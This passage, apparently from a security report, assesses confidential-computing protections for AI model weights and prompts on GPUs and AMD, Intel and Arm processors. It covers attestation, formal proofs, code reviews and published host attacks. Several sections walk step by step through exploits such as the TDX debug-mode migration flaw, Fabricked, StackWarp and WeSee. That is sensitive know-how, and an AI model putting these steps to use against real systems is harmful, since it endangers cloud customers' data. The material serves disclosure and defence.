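The H100 doesn't encrypt its memory, so anyone who could read the memory chips would get the weights, the prompt and the key-value cache. NVIDIA relies instead on sealing the memory in the same package as the GPU, which prevents an attacker from slipping an interposer into a slot, as they could with an ordinary memory module. Gu and colleagues treat probing inside the package as out of scope because it is difficult and would probably destroy the chip. That seems a reasonable assumption for most thieves, but a government that wanted a particular model might have the equipment and be able to practise the attack on several chips.

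Accounts differ on whether Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, encrypts its memory. Chrapek and colleagues write that it does. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe Blackwell's encrypted links but don't list memory encryption among its features, although they mention keys for "GPU memories" in passing. Without a clearer statement from NVIDIA, a developer should assume that the weights are in plaintext in Blackwell's memory too.

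The host can't read leftover data by resetting the GPU, because the firmware deletes the session keys and wipes the memory before the host can access it again.

### Admitting the GPU into private memory

Bounce buffers add copying and encryption work to every transfer. They also require NVIDIA to protect each data path separately. Gu and colleagues found plaintext headers, which shows how easily some data gets missed. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), a standard from the PCIe industry group, removes the need for bounce buffers by extending the guest's trust to the device.

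TDISP relies on a trusted manager at each end. On the processor's side, this is the TDX module, the AMD Secure Processor or Arm's RMM. On the device's side, it is a component of the GPU. A GPU joins a guest as follows:

1. The host asks the two managers to connect. They authenticate over SPDM and set up keys for the link.
2. The hardware at both ends begins to encrypt and authenticate PCIe packets, using a feature called Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE).
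3. The host assigns the GPU to the guest. The GPU locks its configuration, so the host can't change it after the guest has checked it.
4. The processor's manager passes the GPU's certificates and measurements to the guest, which decides whether to accept the GPU.
5. If the guest accepts, the processor's input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), which controls what devices can access, lets the GPU read and write the guest's private memory.

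Intel's system for extending protection to the GPU is called TDX Connect. The TDX module manages the GPU's address translations, as it does for the guest. Each trusted packet carries a marker bit. AMD's SEV-TIO (Trusted I/O) keeps an IOMMU table of the devices a guest has accepted, and the guest's attestation report shows whether the platform supports SEV-TIO. Arm calls its version device assignment.

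Admitting the GPU to the guest's trust boundary requires the customer to trust it more. With bounce buffers, a GPU with compromised firmware gets only what the guest sends it. Once admitted, it could also read or corrupt private memory that the guest never meant to share.

Products have been slow to support TDISP. Blackwell GPUs have it, but Hopper GPUs don't. Nertney and Mandakolathur say it works on Blackwell with compatible processors, firmware and drivers, but elsewhere in the same white paper they describe it as a future option. Gu and colleagues found in the notes for driver version 590 that both generations still used only bounce buffers. The June 2026 benchmarks also used bounce buffers for GPU transfers, even though they ran on a newer driver and the TDX module series that introduced TDX Connect.

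Operating system support is also incomplete. Linux first supported PCIe link encryption and device authentication in version 6.19, released in February 2026, and the Arm patches were still drafts after that release. A developer who rents a confidential GPU server today should expect it to use bounce buffers unless the provider can show otherwise.

### Traffic between GPUs

A large model doesn't fit in one GPU's memory, which is 80 gigabytes on the H100s that Gu and colleagues used. So serving software splits the weights across several GPUs, which exchange intermediate results over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs, and through dedicated switch chips. These results depend on the prompt, so someone who could read the traffic might learn about the hospital's patients.

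Hopper's basic confidential mode gives each guest a single GPU. NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* describe an extension that lets several such guests share a server. For larger models, NVIDIA added Protected PCIe, a mode that gives one guest all eight GPUs and all four switches in a server. Traffic between the guest and the GPUs is encrypted, but the GPUs exchange data with each other in plaintext for speed. Attestation covers the switches as well as the GPUs. Other customers can't reach the links between GPUs because one guest holds everything attached to them, so the main remaining risk is someone tapping the circuit board.

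Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic with dedicated hardware. According to NVIDIA, its B200 and B300 servers can protect up to eight GPUs together this way. Software support came later than the chips. In the NVIDIA forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user reported that NVLink disappeared when they started a confidential VM with eight GPUs, and was told to wait for a later release. Another post reports working eight-GPU systems with the 590 driver.

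The June 2026 benchmarks confirm that confidential guests can use eight B200s over NVLink. Traffic between GPUs was slower with confidential mode on, which is consistent with the hardware encrypting it. The tests don't show whether the encryption would withstand an attacker.

### The Vera Rubin rack

NVIDIA's newest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, connects 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera processors in one rack, and NVIDIA lists it as in full production. Because Vera supports CCA, the rack doesn't need Intel or AMD chips for its confidential VMs. NVIDIA's previous processor, Grace, doesn't support confidential computing, so racks that pair Grace with Blackwell GPUs have no confidential VM whose protection could extend to the GPUs.

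NVIDIA describes the rack as a single trusted execution environment. Each Vera processor connects to two GPUs over NVLink-C2C, a hardware-encrypted chip-to-chip link that replaces PCIe between them. NVLink traffic among the 72 GPUs is also encrypted, and TDISP and IDE protect other devices such as network cards. Customers can use NVIDIA's attestation service to check the processors, GPUs, network cards and firmware against reference values that NVIDIA supplies.

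These are the manufacturer's claims. Gu and colleagues tested an H100, and the June 2026 benchmarks used B200s, so neither study covers the rack. The rack contains 18 separate trays, each with two processors, so a model that uses all 72 GPUs would probably run across many guests, and a customer would need to verify every one. NVIDIA's description doesn't explain how the guests establish trust in each other.

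Buying both the processor and the GPU from NVIDIA changes whom the developer has to trust. With an Intel processor and an H100, a serious flaw in either company's chip could expose the model's weights, because both chips handle them in plaintext. With Vera Rubin, the developer depends on fewer companies, but one stolen NVIDIA root key could let an attacker forge attestation reports for the whole rack.

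| | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200, B300) | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor that runs the guest | Intel with TDX or AMD with SEV-SNP | Intel with TDX or AMD with SEV-SNP | NVIDIA Vera with Arm CCA |
| Traffic between processor and GPU | Encrypted through bounce buffers | Encrypted through bounce buffers; TDISP in hardware | Encrypted on NVLink-C2C |
| Traffic between GPUs | Plaintext in the eight-GPU mode | Encrypted | Encrypted |
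| GPU memory | Plaintext | Accounts differ | Described as protected; encryption not specified |
| Largest protected group | 8 GPUs | 8 GPUs | 72 GPUs |
| Independent evidence | Gu and colleagues' study of data paths | Speed tests that are consistent with encryption | None found; NVIDIA's own description |

In October 2026, NVIDIA also introduced Confidential Bare Metal, which runs without the provider's hypervisor. According to the Chinese news outlet Jiemian (界面新闻, *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据*, 2026), it lets developers of frontier models run them on dedicated servers owned by cloud providers and other companies. NVIDIA says that the model's owner operates and verifies the environment, while the infrastructure provider is outside the trust boundary. NVIDIA's product page doesn't explain how it protects against a provider that controls the server's firmware or has physical access.

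### Tying the two reports together

The developer's key server receives the processor's report on the guest. It has no direct connection to the GPU, so the guest or the host has to forward the GPU's report. Both reports can be genuine and still describe different machines.

A provider could start the developer's guest on a server whose GPU is in ordinary mode, obtain a valid report from a confidential H100 elsewhere, and send it to the key server along with the guest's report. If the key server checks the two reports separately, it will release the key. If the guest then copies the weights to the local GPU without checking it, the host can read them from GPU memory. Putting the same nonce in both reports doesn't prevent this, because the provider can pass the nonce to the distant GPU, as an attacker does in the relay attacks on attested TLS.

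The guest can prevent this because its driver negotiates keys directly with the attached GPU. The measured boot image can include a verifier that accepts a GPU only if its report comes from the chip at the other end of that key exchange. The guest can also add a hash of the GPU's report to the 64-byte field in its own report, next to the hash of its public key. The key server can then confirm that approved software checked this particular GPU. If a model runs on eight GPUs, the guest needs to check all of them, because each one holds part of the weights.

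*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes a guest whose kernel module requests attestation reports from the GPUs and sends them, with the guest's own report, to a policy service running in its own TEE. If both reports pass, the service gives the module a key to sign a hash of the AI application. Only after the module has signed the hash does the service release the decryption keys. Neither hardware report protects against administrators of Kubernetes, the software that many companies use to manage their applications, who can often open a command line inside a confidential VM. *ENCLAVEX* therefore gives the decryption keys to the application alone and disables memory dumps in the guest's kernel.

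Commercial services also check both reports. NVIDIA's attestation service accepts the GPU's report together with TDX or SEV-SNP measurements, and IN2P3's *Confidential AI with GPU Acceleration* describes a similar arrangement in Intel Trust Authority. These services still need evidence that links the GPU to the guest, because two valid reports in one request could come from different servers.

All of these schemes depend on the processor's report being genuine, because it identifies the software that checked the GPU. An attacker who can forge that report can claim that a check took place when it didn't. TEE.fail, a physical attack published in 2025, used stolen signing keys to make unprotected GPU workloads appear protected.

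## What formal proofs and code reviews have found

An attestation report identifies the firmware on a server but doesn't show whether that firmware works correctly. A serious bug in the TDX module, AMD's Secure Processor or Arm's RMM could let the host read the model's weights even though every signature and hash checks out. Researchers can look for such bugs without attacking a live service, using formal proofs and code reviews. A formal proof shows mathematically that a program keeps a stated security property in every possible execution. In a code review, experts read the source code and design documents to look for mistakes. A proof rules out whole classes of error, but only for the chosen property, code version and model of the hardware. A review can examine any part of the code or design, but reviewers can miss mistakes.

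### The proof for Arm's prototype

Arm leaves more of the isolation to firmware than AMD does, so it had a strong reason to verify that firmware early. Li, Li and colleagues (2022) proved two properties of an early version of the RMM and the Monitor in *Design and Verification of the Arm Confidential Compute Architecture*. Confidentiality means that only a Realm can observe the changes it makes to its private data. Integrity means that a Realm never observes a change to its private data that it didn't make. The hypervisor can still take a page away without violating integrity, because the Realm then faults instead of reading different data.

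The researchers expressed both properties by describing an imaginary machine in which every Realm has its own memory and registers, which no other software can reach. Six rules state when data may cross the boundary, for example when a Realm writes to shared memory. The researchers then proved that a Realm on the real system always reads the same data as it would on the imaginary machine. To connect this result to the actual code, they built 45 layers of description, starting from a model of the processor, and proved that each layer behaves like the next. Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified the steps. To learn what has been proved, a reader needs only the 200 or so lines that describe the imaginary machine. The team published the proofs, with instructions for checking them again, in VeriGu's code repository *Design and Verification of the Arm Confidential Compute Architecture*.

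The work uncovered several bugs, which Arm's developers confirmed:

- *Leaked registers.* Neither the RMM nor the Monitor cleared certain registers before returning to the hypervisor, so parts of a Realm's saved state could leak to the host.
- *Two pages for one address.* The hypervisor could create two pages of data for the same Realm address and have the RMM swap one for the other. A host could have used this to change what the hospital's guest read from its list of clinicians.
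- *Operations out of order.* Arm processors may carry out memory operations in a different order from the one in the program. When the prototype deleted the record of a virtual processor, it removed the record from a list and then lowered a counter. Another processor could see the counter reach zero and reuse the list before the record was gone.

A reviewer would struggle to spot the ordering bug because the code looks correct when read from top to bottom. Li and colleagues found it by modelling the reordering.

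The proof leaves out about 600 lines of start-up code and the cryptographic library that the RMM uses for attestation, so a flaw in that library could undermine a Realm's token even if the isolation held. It also assumes that the compiler follows Arm's standard for using registers. It does not cover physical attacks or side channels. No CCA chips existed at the time, and the researchers ran the software on a simulator. The proof therefore applies to the hardware as Arm specified it, and a chip that departs from the specification could break the guarantee.

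### Why the proof doesn't extend to RMM 2.0

Li and colleagues needed 20,600 lines of Coq for roughly 4,000 lines of firmware, about five lines of proof per line of code. Someone has to adapt the proof when the code changes. Columbia Engineering's *new computing architecture protects sensitive private data* acknowledges this. The announcement, from the university where most of the team worked, also mentions research into verifying updates step by step.

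The firmware has changed a great deal since the prototype, which offered the hypervisor 19 commands. The *Change-log and Release notes* for TF-RMM, the open-source RMM, lists many additions up to version 0.9.0, which begins to follow the RMM 2.0 beta. The RMM can now assign devices to Realms, manage the hardware that controls those devices' access to memory, and keep its state when the operator replaces it with a newer version.

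Some of these changes affect facts that the proof relied on. Li and colleagues showed that the part of the RMM's own page table shared by all processors never changes after start-up, but version 0.9.0 adds a library for changing the RMM's mappings while it runs. The proof also relied on each locked section of code writing at most one page-table entry, whereas RMM 2.0 has commands that map a whole range of pages. The old proof therefore doesn't establish that the new code is safe, though it may well be.

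The bug fixes in version 0.9.0 are a reason for caution. Several concern Planes, a feature that divides a Realm into isolated parts and was missing from the prototype. One fixed a copy-and-paste mistake that leaked a Realm's timer to the host, and another fixed an off-by-one error that allowed access outside the intended data.

Arm also uses methods that work better when code changes. Its engineers applied formal techniques to the RMM's specification and a prototype while both were in development, and Arm's product teams adopted the work, according to the programme of a programming languages conference (SPLASH, 2023). *RealmEye* (2026) lists the techniques as theorem proving, model checking and tests of how the code behaves when several processors run it at once. A model checker turns code into logical formulas and searches automatically for an input that breaks a stated rule. In *Verifying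 components of Arm(R) Confidential Computing Architecture with ESBMC*, Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) ran another model checker on the RMM because a single tool may miss bugs, and they found places where the code didn't meet its specification.

None of this work covered a CCA chip on the market. Microsoft and NVIDIA may ship modified versions of the RMM with Cobalt 200 and Vera, so a developer who rents one of those chips would need a review of the version running on it.

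### Three reviews of TDX

Intel has opened its TDX source code to outside reviewers three times. Google Cloud and Google Project Zero, a group that looks for unknown security flaws, reviewed version 1.0 before its release. *Technical Report of Joint Security Review by Microsoft and Intel* (Hania, Villard and colleagues, 2024) then covered version 1.5. Google also reviewed version 1.5 in 2025, and *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, February 2026) reported the results.

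| | Google, version 1.0 | Microsoft, version 1.5 | Google, version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent | 9 months in 2022 | 4 months, including two weeks on site | Second and third quarters of 2025 |
| Scope | TDX module, both loaders and MCHECK | TDX module and both loaders | TDX module, with a brief look at the loaders |
| Method | Review of pre-release source code, with static analysis (automated checks of code without running it) | Manual review; tests in a purpose-built emulator | Review of the module's functions; static analysis; tests on a real TDX server; AI models |
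| Confirmed vulnerabilities | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Other results | 5 areas to harden | 15 recommendations for hardening | Several lesser weaknesses |

*Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (Weerasena, Das and Mishra, 2026) reports that the Google team considered 81 possible lines of attack on version 1.0. Intel fixed the 10 confirmed vulnerabilities before the product's release. Microsoft's team examined 29 lines of attack and wrote Cornelius, an emulator that runs the TDX module without TDX hardware, which it has since released as open source.

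For the 2025 review, Google used its Gemini models to look for vulnerabilities and variants of known ones. Conventional static analysis tools found little. Neither review of version 1.5 covered MCHECK, the step that verifies the memory configuration at boot, and Google's team couldn't get the source code for MCHECK. Hania and colleagues note that the security of the loaders and the module depends on MCHECK.

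Live migration accounts for six of the eleven vulnerabilities that the two teams found in version 1.5. The feature is complicated because the host has to move a guest that it isn't allowed to read. According to Swidowski and colleagues, version 1.5 added 34,862 lines of code to the module, about eight times the size of the firmware in Arm's proof. At five lines of Coq per line of code, proving the additions alone would take around 170,000 lines.

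One flaw that Microsoft found would have defeated the developer's key server. During a migration, the guest's measurements travel with its other data, protected by a key that the migration helpers agree on. A dishonest host could create a malicious guest and a malicious helper, which would give the host that key. The host could then decrypt the guest's data, replace the measurements with those of the developer's approved image and import the result. The TDX module would produce a genuine report for the malicious guest containing the approved hash, and the key server would release the weights key.

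A developer who refused migratable guests was exposed too, because the host could also change the setting that marks a guest as migratable. Intel fixed the flaw by ensuring that the report always contains the hash of the helper on the receiving side, so a malicious helper would show up there.

### How a host could switch a guest into debug mode

The most serious flaw found in Google's 2025 review, CVE-2025-30513, could be exploited on a guest that had already passed attestation. For example, the developer's key server could check the guest, verify that debug mode is off and release the key to the model weights. The provider could then start migrating the guest to a server with a malicious hypervisor.

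1. The hypervisor creates an empty trust domain and asks the TDX module to import the guest's fixed settings, including the one that keeps debug mode off.
2. The import takes a while, so the module pauses between chunks if an interrupt is waiting. The hypervisor floods the processor with interrupts, and the module hands back control after it has written the debug setting.
3. The module still has the domain marked as uninitialized. The hypervisor can therefore call the function that sets up a new domain from scratch. It requests debug mode and deliberately includes an invalid value for another setting.
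4. The module turns debug mode on, reaches the invalid value and rejects the call, but doesn't undo the change it has already made.
5. The hypervisor resumes the import. The module checked the debug setting when it first arrived and doesn't check it again.
6. With the domain in debug mode, the hypervisor can read its control data, which includes the key that decrypts the guest's memory as it arrives from the other server.

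The failed setup call also leaves the copy with no virtual processors, so the copy can't run, but the attacker needs only its data. Swidowski and colleagues demonstrated the attack with a single server as both source and destination. In that case the host never has to finish the migration. It can leave the original guest running and export its pages at any time, which would give the host the hospital's prompts as they arrive as well as the weights.

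Intel's fix puts the domain in a separate state as soon as an import begins, and the module refuses the ordinary setup call in that state. Depending on the processor, the fix requires module version 1.5.24, 1.5.25 or 2.0.14, or later. Only guests that allow migration were vulnerable, and the attestation report shows whether a guest does. Swidowski and colleagues advise customers to refuse migration until the fix is fully deployed, and then to set a minimum version for any server that a guest may move to.

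Google found no evidence that anyone had used these vulnerabilities against its customers. That is reassuring about Google Cloud, but it doesn't cover other providers, and a provider that attacked its own customers would be unlikely to report it.

The other four vulnerabilities exposed the module's own memory. One let a malicious host read up to 8 kilobytes beyond the intended data. The remaining three involved speculative execution, in which a processor runs instructions ahead of time and may leave traces of data it shouldn't have read.

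### AMD's firmware

Google also tested AMD's Secure Processor in 2022 and found critical vulnerabilities, according to Weerasena and colleagues. That review doesn't cover the firmware AMD has written since. Li and colleagues also contrast their proof with SEV-SNP and TDX, which depend on firmware and microcode that nobody had formally verified at the time of their paper.

Weerasena and colleagues, one of whom works at AMD, have since made a start by building a mathematical model from the SEV specification, adding features of SEV-ES and SEV-SNP, and checking it for confidentiality, integrity and availability. This could reveal a flaw in the design, but the firmware could still have bugs even if the design is sound.

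The model also differs from the product. It uses "memory versioning" to detect when old data has been put back, whereas SEV-SNP relies on blocking the host's writes. The result therefore applies to real chips only if blocking writes works as well as versioning.

### Whether fewer reported bugs mean a safer product

Intel argues that its products are safer because AMD has disclosed more vulnerabilities. In its yearly security report, Intel (2026) counts the flaws each company reported in its confidential computing firmware from 2023 to 2025.

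| | AMD | Intel |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the company itself | 36 | 26 |
| Found by outsiders | 19 | 5 |
| Total | 55 | 31 |

AMD's total is 77% higher, but the number of published bugs depends on how many there were, how hard people looked, and what the company chose to disclose. According to Intel's own report, 2023 was the first full year in which AMD published the flaws it had found internally. A company that starts to disclose more will look worse for a while, even if its code is improving.

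Outsiders found almost four times as many flaws in AMD's firmware as in Intel's. This is the better argument for Intel because neither company controls what outsiders look for, but researchers had more time with AMD's product, since SEV-SNP reached the market before TDX. Intel also has the lower total even though it invited Google and Microsoft to search its code. That would be strong evidence for Intel if AMD's code had received less scrutiny, but the counts don't show how much either company's code received.

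The totals may also leave out much of what the joint reviews found. Intel fixed the 10 flaws in version 1.0 before release, so a count of flaws in finished products might omit them. The six vulnerabilities from the Microsoft review have only four CVE numbers, because three of them share one. The five from the Google review became public in February 2026, after the period that Intel counted. The three reviews found 21 vulnerabilities but may have added as few as four to Intel's total.

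Counting also gives CVE-2025-30513, which exposed a guest's entire memory, the same weight as a speculative read that leaks a little of the module's memory. Severity scores don't fully solve this. The flaw that let a host forge attestation reports scored only 6.0 out of 10, a medium rating. Arm CCA could look the safest of the three designs by flaw count simply because so few people run it.

The repeated reviews of TDX are more informative than the totals. By 2025, Intel had fixed everything that Microsoft's team reported, but Google still found a flaw that scored 7.9, as high as any on Microsoft's list. It was in live migration, which Microsoft's team had examined closely. Either that team missed the flaw or Intel introduced it later. The module has grown quickly, so more flaws of the same kind probably remain.

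## Attacks by a host that controls only software

Other researchers have attacked running servers rather than only reading code. They controlled only what a dishonest cloud provider could control in software, namely the hypervisor and sometimes the motherboard firmware. AMD and Intel sell confidential VMs as protection against this attacker, so each successful attack counts against the product's main claim. The experiments ran on lab machines and are not evidence that any provider has attacked a customer.

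### Fabricked: diverting the Secure Processor's writes

AMD builds its server processors from several smaller chips joined by a network. Part of that network, the Data Fabric, sends each memory request either to main memory or to a device, following routes stored in configuration registers. The Secure Processor locks the memory routes, but the device routes stay unlocked until the motherboard's UEFI firmware, which sets them, sends the Secure Processor a message.

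Schlüter and colleagues changed a server board's UEFI so that it never sent the message that locks the device routes. The routes stayed open to changes, and the Secure Processor started SEV-SNP without checking that they were locked. Their attacker controls the hypervisor and the UEFI, has no physical access, and doesn't need to interrupt the guest after every instruction.

The open lock would do little harm if the Data Fabric followed AMD's documentation, because SEV-SNP keeps nothing sensitive in device memory. As documented, the Data Fabric uses the memory routes when a main core accesses main memory, but it checks the device routes first when the Secure Processor does. A device route that covers the Reverse Map Table (RMP) therefore diverts the Secure Processor's writes when it should be filling in the table. The writes are lost, the start-up still reports success, and the RMP still contains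 whatever the hypervisor put there beforehand.

The RMP also protects itself, because some of its entries cover the memory that holds the table. A hypervisor that supplies those entries can leave the table writable and later remove the protection from any page. The researchers used this in two ways:

- *Switching on debug mode.* The Secure Processor keeps each guest's settings in an encrypted page, and only the RMP stops the host from overwriting it. The hypervisor can't choose the decrypted value, but scrambling the right block turns the debug setting on about half the time. Over 1,006 runs, the attack needed 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds on average, and the guest couldn't detect the failures. The Secure Processor then decrypts any of the guest's pages for the host.
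- *Forging the measurement.* The same page holds the hash of the boot image. The host starts its own image, replaces the hash with that of an approved one, and gets a report with a genuine signature and a false measurement. This worked every time.

With debug mode, the host can wait until the developer's key server has checked the guest and released the weights key, then read the weights, the hospital's prompts and the keys that the guest shares with its GPU. If the attacker forges a measurement, the key server sends the weights key directly to the attacker's guest.

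The researchers tested only a Zen 5 server processor, the EPYC 9135, because they had no suitable board for older generations. (Zen is AMD's name for its core designs, and SEV-SNP began with Zen 3.) AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) describes the flaw, CVE-2025-54510, as affecting "some Zen 5-based products" but also lists patches for Zen 3 and Zen 4 servers. AMD traces the flaw to firmware that didn't verify the lock. Schlüter and colleagues warn that checking the lock isn't enough, because UEFI could create a harmful route before setting the lock. The Secure Processor would also have to redo its own map of memory afterwards. AMD doesn't say in its bulletin whether the patch does this, or whether the odd routing order is a hardware bug.

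Some motherboards accept only firmware signed by their manufacturer. This restriction would stop an intruder from installing a modified UEFI, but not a large cloud provider that designs its own boards.

SEV-SNP's start-up has had other flaws. In February, AMD (2026) disclosed one in the initialization of the RMP, rated 6.9 out of 10 for severity. In May, AMD (2026) reported a missing lock on a different set of registers.

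### StackWarp: moving the guest's stack pointer

SEV-SNP guards the saved copy of a guest's registers, but StackWarp changes a register while the guest is running.

Many processors use simultaneous multithreading (SMT) to run two threads on each core. The threads have separate registers but share much of the core's hardware, including the stack engine. A program keeps temporary values and return addresses on its stack, and a register called the stack pointer marks the top. The stack engine speeds up programs by tracking changes to that pointer before the core carries out the instructions that make them.

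In *StackWarp*, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues flipped configuration bits from one of a core's threads while a guest ran test programs on the other, and found an undocumented setting that switches off the stack engine for the whole core. The two threads don't synchronize this setting properly. If the hypervisor changes the setting just as the guest stores a value on its stack, the value reaches memory but the stack pointer doesn't move. The delayed move takes effect when the engine is switched back on. A hypervisor can use this to shift the guest's stack pointer by a chosen amount, up to 640 bytes in either direction.

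A wrong stack pointer makes a program read the wrong value or return to the wrong place. In the attack on OpenSSH, the standard program for remote logins, a function that looks up the user's password entry returns too far up the chain of calls. Because its result isn't zero, the program accepts the login without comparing the passwords.

| Target | What the attacker gains | Successes | Processor |
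|---|---|---|---|
| RSA signature code | The server's private key, from one faulty signature | Effectively 100%, with retries | Zen 4 and Zen 5 |
| OpenSSH | A login without the password | 7 of 10 | EPYC 9124 (Zen 4) |
| sudo, which grants administrator rights | Full control as the root user | 16 of 20 | EPYC 9124 (Zen 4) |
| Linux kernel | Code execution in the kernel | 10 of 10 | Ryzen 7 PRO 7840U (Zen 4) |

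The failed attempts on OpenSSH and sudo each took less than 8 seconds and didn't crash the guest, so an attacker could try again. The kernel result is weaker evidence because the researchers list that Ryzen chip as lacking SEV, so the test can't have run in a protected guest.

All eight processors they examined, from Zen 1 to Zen 5, had the synchronization bug. Only two, both EPYC server chips, supported any form of SEV, and only the EPYC 9124 supported SEV-SNP. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* lists Zen 1 and Zen 2 servers as not affected, probably because they don't have SEV-SNP, and gives patches for Zen 3, 4 and 5. AMD blames inadequate access controls on the setting. It released new microcode, the low-level code inside the processor that carries out complex instructions, in July 2025 and disclosed the flaw in January 2026.

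A customer can also avoid sharing a core by using an SEV-SNP option that keeps the neighbouring thread idle while the guest runs. The attestation report shows whether the option is on. Zhang and colleagues couldn't test it because Linux's KVM hypervisor didn't support it yet. Shadow stacks, which keep a protected copy of each return address, would turn the kernel attack into a crash but wouldn't stop the attack on sudo, because that attack changes data.

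### CacheWarp: bringing back old data

A processor holds recent writes in its caches and copies them to main memory later. The INVD instruction empties the caches without copying anything back. In CacheWarp, published in 2023, a malicious hypervisor interrupts the guest, keeps selected cached writes and discards the rest. The guest then continues with older values from memory.

This breaks AMD's rule that a guest always reads the value it last wrote. On the list of clinicians, the newer entry "denied" could be lost from the cache, leaving the older entry "allowed" in memory. The RMP can't prevent this, because the hypervisor never writes to the guest's memory.

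AMD issued a microcode patch for Zen 3 and found that the flaw didn't affect Zen 4. It offered no fix for Zen 1 or Zen 2, saying SEV and SEV-ES were never designed to protect memory integrity.

Zen 4 and Zen 5 have a related problem in the Secure Processor. According to AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access*, a host setting can make the Secure Processor ignore the main cores' caches. When it then copies a guest's page, it may read old data from memory and lose the guest's latest changes.

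### Heckler and WeSee: false interrupts

A hypervisor has to send interrupts to its guests, for example when a network packet arrives. The guest's kernel responds by running a handler, and some handlers change the interrupted program's registers. Schlüter, Sridhara and colleagues (2024) exploited this in *HECKLER*.

Linux reserves interrupt 128 for old 32-bit programs to request kernel services. The handler puts its result in a register and returns to the program. Suppose a login program has just stored a 0 in that register to indicate a wrong password. If the hypervisor sends interrupt 128 at that moment, the handler replaces the 0 with an error code, and the program accepts the login because it treats any nonzero value as success.

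On SEV-SNP, one injected interrupt is estimated to get past OpenSSH about 45% of the time, and the attack on sudo always worked. On TDX, both attacks always worked, but the target programs had been modified to include a loop that waited for the interrupt. The TDX test therefore shows that the interrupt gets through and changes the result, but not that an attacker could time it against an unmodified program.

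AMD's processors also let the hypervisor inject false error signals, such as a division by zero. Some statistical programs respond to such errors by discarding or replacing a value, so the host could corrupt their results. TDX blocks this type of injection.

*WESEE* (Schlüter, Sridhara and colleagues, 2024) showed that the hypervisor can abuse the AMD exception that makes an SEV-SNP guest copy registers to a page shared with the hypervisor. The hypervisor raises the exception itself and supplies a false reason for it. The guest's handler then copies out a register that should stay secret, or writes the hypervisor's value into the guest's memory.

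With enough of these exceptions, the researchers could read and write memory at will on an EPYC 9124. They recovered the session key of an NGINX web server's encrypted connection in about six seconds, disabled a firewall and opened a root shell. If the hospital's prompts arrived over such a connection, its session key would decrypt them.

Intel and AMD treated the interrupt attacks as bugs in guest software, and the fixes are in the Linux kernel. On TDX, the kernel now checks whether interrupt 128 came from outside. On SEV-SNP, it turns off support for 32-bit programs by default. Against WeSee, the kernel checks that the guest really executed an instruction that needs the hypervisor. Tenable's *CVE-2024-25742* lists kernels before version 6.9 as vulnerable. The WeSee paper reports that even a patched guest could leak 8 bytes before it detected the attack and stopped, and that a complete software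 check is hard to write.

A more thorough fix would filter interrupts before they reach the guest's kernel. AMD's optional modes could support this with help from a service module, but Linux has been slow to adopt them. Wang, an AMD engineer, reports in *Securing Interrupt Delivery for SEV-SNP Guests* (2025) that the kernel's developers rejected AMD's preferred mode. In December 2025, Wang described the alternative as a finished proof of concept that still had to be merged into the main kernel. Microsoft told the researchers that Azure's confidential VMs already used the modes and weren't vulnerable, according to Ahoi Attacks' *Breaking Confidential VMs with Malicious Interrupts* (2024).

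### The microcode signature flaw

AMD processors are supposed to load only microcode updates that AMD has signed. Google researchers found that the signature check relied on an insecure hash function, so someone with administrator rights on the host could load their own microcode (The Hacker News, 2025).

Every SEV-SNP protection depends on the processor executing instructions correctly, so this flaw undermines the whole design. Google released a test payload to demonstrate it. AMD lists processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5 as affected and says that malicious microcode could compromise a guest's confidentiality and integrity.

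According to Ubuntu's *CVE-2024-56161*, only a new BIOS from the server's manufacturer corrects the signature check. The accompanying update to the Secure Processor's firmware lets a guest confirm the repair through attestation. A provider that installed only the firmware package from its Linux distribution would still have the flaw.

### TDX and CCA

Heckler is the only one of these attacks that researchers have demonstrated on TDX. WeSee fails on TDX because the processor doesn't let the host inject the equivalent exception, and the guest gets the exception's details from the TDX module instead of a register that the hypervisor can change. Zhang and colleagues repeated their search for StackWarp on a Xeon Gold 6526Y and found no setting on one thread that altered a guest running on the other. CacheWarp and the signature flaw come from mistakes in AMD's processors.

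Fabricked is harder to rule out on TDX. TDX also treats the motherboard firmware as untrusted, but Intel checks its configuration with MCHECK. Schlüter and colleagues couldn't experiment with Intel's equivalent because the routing and the checks are undocumented. *FABRICKED* reports that Google's review of TDX found no weakness of this kind, but the earlier *HECKLER* reports that Google found a way for untrusted firmware to run its own code inside trusted firmware during early boot. Intel fixed the vulnerabilities found in that review before release.

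Intel's list may be shorter partly because its chips are much harder to study. A hostile host could also fully compromise a TDX guest through the migration flaw CVE-2025-30513.

No comparable experiment on a CCA chip appears to have been published. WeSee found no similar exception handler on CCA. Fabricked was not tested on CCA for lack of hardware, but Arm's public documents suggest that all boot code must be signed, which would block a modified UEFI. Both conclusions are judgments about the design. Outsiders will find it difficult to test Realms until cloud providers rent them out or suitable servers go on sale.

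### How a fix shows up in an attestation report

Each security version number in an SEV-SNP report is between 0 and 255. AMD raises a component's number when it fixes a security flaw, so the developer can require the fix by raising the minimum number the key server accepts.

The chip's signing key, the VCEK, changes with these numbers, which is meant to stop a host from installing old, flawed firmware and claiming a newer version. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, describe how this works on Milan, the Zen 3 server chips. For a component at version v, the chip hashes a secret S repeatedly:

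K_v = H^(255 − v)(S)

H is the hash function, and the exponent is the number of times the chip applies it. Version 29 takes 226 hashes and version 28 takes 227. Anyone who extracts the value for version 28 can calculate the values for older versions by hashing further, but calculating the value for version 29 would require reversing the hash. The chip uses the result for each component in the calculation for the next.

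The table gives AMD's severity scores out of 10 and the minimum versions it published for the standard models in each series. The scores come from different editions of the scoring system, so small differences between them mean little.

| Attack | AMD's rating | Patch | What to look for in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| CacheWarp | 5.3, medium | November 2023 | EPYC 7003: firmware 0x14 and microcode 0xD1 |
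| Microcode signature flaw | 7.2, high | From December 2024 | Firmware 0x18 on EPYC 7003, 0x17 on 9004 |
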